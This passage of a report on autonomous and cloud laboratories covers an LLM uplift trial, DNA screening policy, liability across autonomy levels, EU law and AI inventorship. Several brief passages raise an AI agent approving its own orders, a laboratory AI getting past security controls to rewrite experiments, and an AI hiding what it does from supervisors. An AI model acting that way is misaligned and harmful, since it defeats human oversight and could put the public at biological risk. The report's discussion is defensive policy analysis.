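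Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, or roughly 31 people and 14. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, and the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is weak evidence that language models make no difference, but good evidence that most novices fail with or without them.

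Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

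Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it relies on tacit skill, but more than half of each group managed it. Some of the difficulty was in planning rather than manual skill, since the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

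Every participant in the trial had to do the physical work, so it doesn't test an automated laboratory. In the rough model above, it measured what happens when advice changes *k* while *s* still depends on people's manual work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a good estimate of the effect once language models are connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, two obstacles that a cloud laboratory removes for paying customers.

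### What a laboratory can check

According to Brockmann and colleagues, a new customer of a cloud laboratory generally creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information. The customer then plans the experiment in the laboratory's software and may send in samples. Brockmann and colleagues consider current screening limited and think it might not stop a determined person who could conceal their identity and intentions.

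Companies that sell synthetic DNA have a more established routine, which Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The provider compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack warns that this screening becomes less reliable when AI designs sequences that look unlike anything in nature. He also says it runs largely on honour, because a company that skips the checks can win the orders that others refuse. He has an interest in stricter rules, which would protect companies like his from such competitors, but the incentive to skip the checks is real.

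A laboratory that runs whole experiments can use similar checks. Some of them disappear if one AI agent both decides what to order and runs the laboratory:

| Check | What it can catch | When one AI agent is both customer and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | A false identity, or an affiliation that doesn't fit the order | Disappears, as there is no outside customer; the laboratory can only verify whoever started the agent |
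| Screening of orders and sequences | Materials or DNA with known dangers | Still works if separate software does it and the agent can't change that software |
| Human review of flagged work | A stated purpose that makes no sense | Disappears unless the laboratory keeps staff to do it |
| Logs | Suspicious patterns across many orders, and evidence afterwards | Still work if the agent can't edit them, but somebody has to read them |

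The most important safeguard lost is the separation between the customer's organisation and the laboratory. When a customer sends an order to a cloud laboratory, staff with no stake in the customer's project can refuse it. If a single agent both places and reviews orders, a bad instruction that leads it to place an order may also lead it to approve that order. Tobias and Wahab consider a worse case, in which a cloud laboratory's central AI system gets past its security controls and rewrites several customers' experiments at once.

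A laboratory can restore some of the separation by preventing the agent from approving its own campaigns, as the designers of the oxidant agent did. For biological work, the person who approves an order should probably also work for a different organisation from the person who wants the result.

Verifying customers has limits even when they are human. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that people had bypassed biosecurity safeguards in its models. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. A check on identity and employment would presumably have approved them, so a laboratory also has to review the experiment itself.

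### The state of screening rules

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US rules on synthetic DNA screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revised version in 2023, which an executive order then made a condition of federal funding. Another order reversed this in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain.

On 5 November 2026, the White House released a national policy that requires anyone receiving federal money for life-sciences research to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the suppliers must verify both the customers and the sequences. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. It quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening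 but doubts whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for the standards, will have enough money.

The new U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't cover privately funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close this gap. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require all providers of synthetic genes to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American customers.

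These rules cover only part of what a self-driving laboratory does. Checking DNA purchases doesn't cover experiments on samples that customers mail to a cloud laboratory. It would also miss DNA that a system such as AutoDNA makes for itself, so it helps that the new policy also covers benchtop machines.

Another US policy, from July 2026, restricts research intended to create or modify certain especially dangerous biological agents, including those first designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved. A person normally decides whether to take a design from the computer to the bench, but software in a self-driving laboratory may take that step within seconds, so the laboratory needs a check at that point.

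Export controls raise a similar difficulty. Brockmann and colleagues explain that sending certain samples, or even technical data, to a cloud laboratory in another country can require a licence. Items not on the official lists can also need one if the sender knows, or the authorities have said, that they may be for a weapons programme. If an agent chose the experiment and sent the instructions, there may be no person who knew the experiment's purpose.

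### Who answers for the result

When an experiment causes harm, at least four parties may share the responsibility: the developer of the software, the operator of the laboratory, the scientist who set the goal, and any body that certified the system as safe. How much each could have done to prevent the harm depends on what the machine was allowed to decide. On Beal and Rogers's scale, the burden might move like this:

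| Level | Developer | Operator | Scientist | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mistakes in calculated volumes or layouts | Maintenance and set-up | Every recipe | Basic safety of the equipment |
| 3 | Software that breaks the limits it was given | Alarms and shut-offs | The search space | Whether the limits and shut-offs work |
| 4 | Unsafe protocols that the machine writes | Letting new protocols run unread | The goal, and changes to the plan | Whether the tests covered this kind of protocol |
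| 5 | The machine's choice of methods | The decision to run it, and the means to stop it | The wording of the goal | Whether any test could justify this much freedom |

Suppose a sealed vial bursts after six hours at 110 °C. At Level 2, a chemist asked for that recipe and should have thought about the pressure. At Level 3, the software chose the recipe, but a chemist allowed it by making the search space too wide. At Level 4, the machine may have written a new procedure that no one read, so more of the blame falls on the developer and on the operator who let it run. At Level 5, the chemist may have asked only for a cheaper way to make a compound and may never have heard of the reaction that burst the vial.

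Le Houx places the liability threshold between Levels 3 and 4 for much the same reason. Above it, responsibility extends to the certifying process. But certification helps only if the certifier accepts some of the liability. Otherwise it may give an operator an excuse without giving an injured person anyone else to claim from.

In real cases, responsibility will rarely be easy to assign. In the GPT-5 protein campaign, a language model designed a faulty glucose-and-ribose plate, a validation program passed it, and a company's robots filled it. If that mistake had injured someone, each party could have pointed to a check that another should have made. Before the first run, a contract should therefore name the person responsible for each check. The laboratory also needs to record who approved each limit and which software version was running, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what happened.

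### What the law requires

Current law focuses mostly on employers and equipment sellers. The EU's Framework Directive on workplace safety (1989) makes employers responsible for their workers' health and safety in every aspect of their work, even if they hire outside experts. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Employers keep these duties at every level of autonomy, but the duties protect workers, so they offer less help to neighbours if something escapes from a laboratory where nobody works. In the US, the Congressional Research Service finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, and the only enforceable penalties it identifies come from a programme that covers certain agents and toxins.

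The EU's AI Act (2024) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A program that a university writes to choose experiments in its own laboratory would probably qualify. A general-purpose language model wouldn't, because its developer sells it for many other uses, and the developer keeps its duties when the model is connected to laboratory robots. A company that also used its self-driving laboratory to test products for sale might lose the exemption, because research would no longer be the system's only purpose.

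The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023), which applies from January 2027, has a narrower exemption for machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This may cover an improvised rig but probably not a commercial robotic arm that stays on the bench for years. Manufacturers of machines that learn must keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The limit on tasks could be awkward for a Level 5 laboratory, whose purpose is to go beyond a task that people have defined.

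Developers may also have to pay for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. A technician hurt by a defective program could claim compensation under it, but a university whose detector was wrecked by one would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

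No law appears to tie a duty to a numbered level of laboratory autonomy. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both mention "varying levels of autonomy", but neither defines those levels. This is probably a good thing, because the published scales often place the same laboratory at different levels. A law covering self-driving laboratories could instead refer to what the machine does, such as choosing experiments or writing new protocols.

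### Why patents need a human inventor

Patent law gives companies a financial reason to keep people involved, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and the major patent offices accept only human inventors. Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a flashlight and a container lid. As Tobias and Wahab recount, US courts upheld the rejection of his applications, and an Australian ruling in his favour was overturned the following year.

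In the US, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and lasting idea of the complete, working thing. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its 2024 guidance, which based inventorship on whether a person made a significant contribution alongside the AI. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception. Using AI therefore doesn't rule out a patent, but a general goal or research plan isn't enough to make someone an inventor.

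Autonomous laboratories can make it unclear who, if anyone, invented a result. A chemist who suspects that a particular catalyst will work and uses robots to confirm it has a strong claim to be the inventor. The claim is weaker if the chemist lists seven catalysts and lets software search 924 combinations. If the chemist asks only for a cheaper process and the software finds one, there may be no inventor. Tobias and Wahab write that they have not yet seen how anyone could patent the results of such a search.

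The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, as its Legal Board of Appeal confirmed in the DABUS case in 2021. But the office doesn't verify that the named person made the invention, and the board added that it knew of no case law that would prevent the user or owner of a machine involved in an invention from naming themselves. A European application may therefore meet the inventor requirement more easily than an American one, although someone could still challenge the named inventor's right to the patent in a national court.

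A company that wants a patent should record who suggested each hypothesis, changed the search space or recognised an unexpected result, with dates. The same record would help after an accident. But companies could be tempted to exaggerate a person's role in it, since the most autonomous results are the hardest to patent. Tobias and Wahab worry that investors will lose interest if they can't protect what these laboratories invent. Companies could keep the inventions secret, but secrecy gives weaker protection and would prevent outside scientists from checking the results.

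### Whether accountability is enough

Tobias and Wahab think the safety and security risks can be overcome if people plan for them, protect the systems against hackers, and keep a human ultimately accountable. They want people who understand each autonomous experiment to review and approve all its plans and code, which the laboratory should then lock against changes. A supervisor should be able to stop the experiment and should report any sign that the AI system is hiding what it does. No legal system holds a machine liable, and they argue that keeping liability with users and developers gives those people a strong reason to be careful.

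The strongest doubt is whether the accountable person can really exercise control. AutoDNA's longest run had 9,365 steps. Reviewing each for one minute would take

$$\frac{9{,}365}{60} \approx 156\ \text{hours}$$

or almost as long as the 162.9-hour run itself. Tobias and Wahab suggest plain-language summaries to make the review easier, but a reviewer who reads only a summary depends on whoever, or whatever, wrote it. The law could still hold that reviewer responsible for a step they had no realistic chance of noticing.

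Liability also does little to deter someone who expects to stay anonymous, and money can't repair every kind of harm. Tobias and Wahab note that self-driving laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the damage from most chemical accidents, but that a small quantity of an organism can reproduce. Their case is therefore much stronger for a laboratory that makes dyes than for one that works with pathogens. In a pathogen laboratory, somebody needs the knowledge, time and authority to refuse an experiment before it starts.
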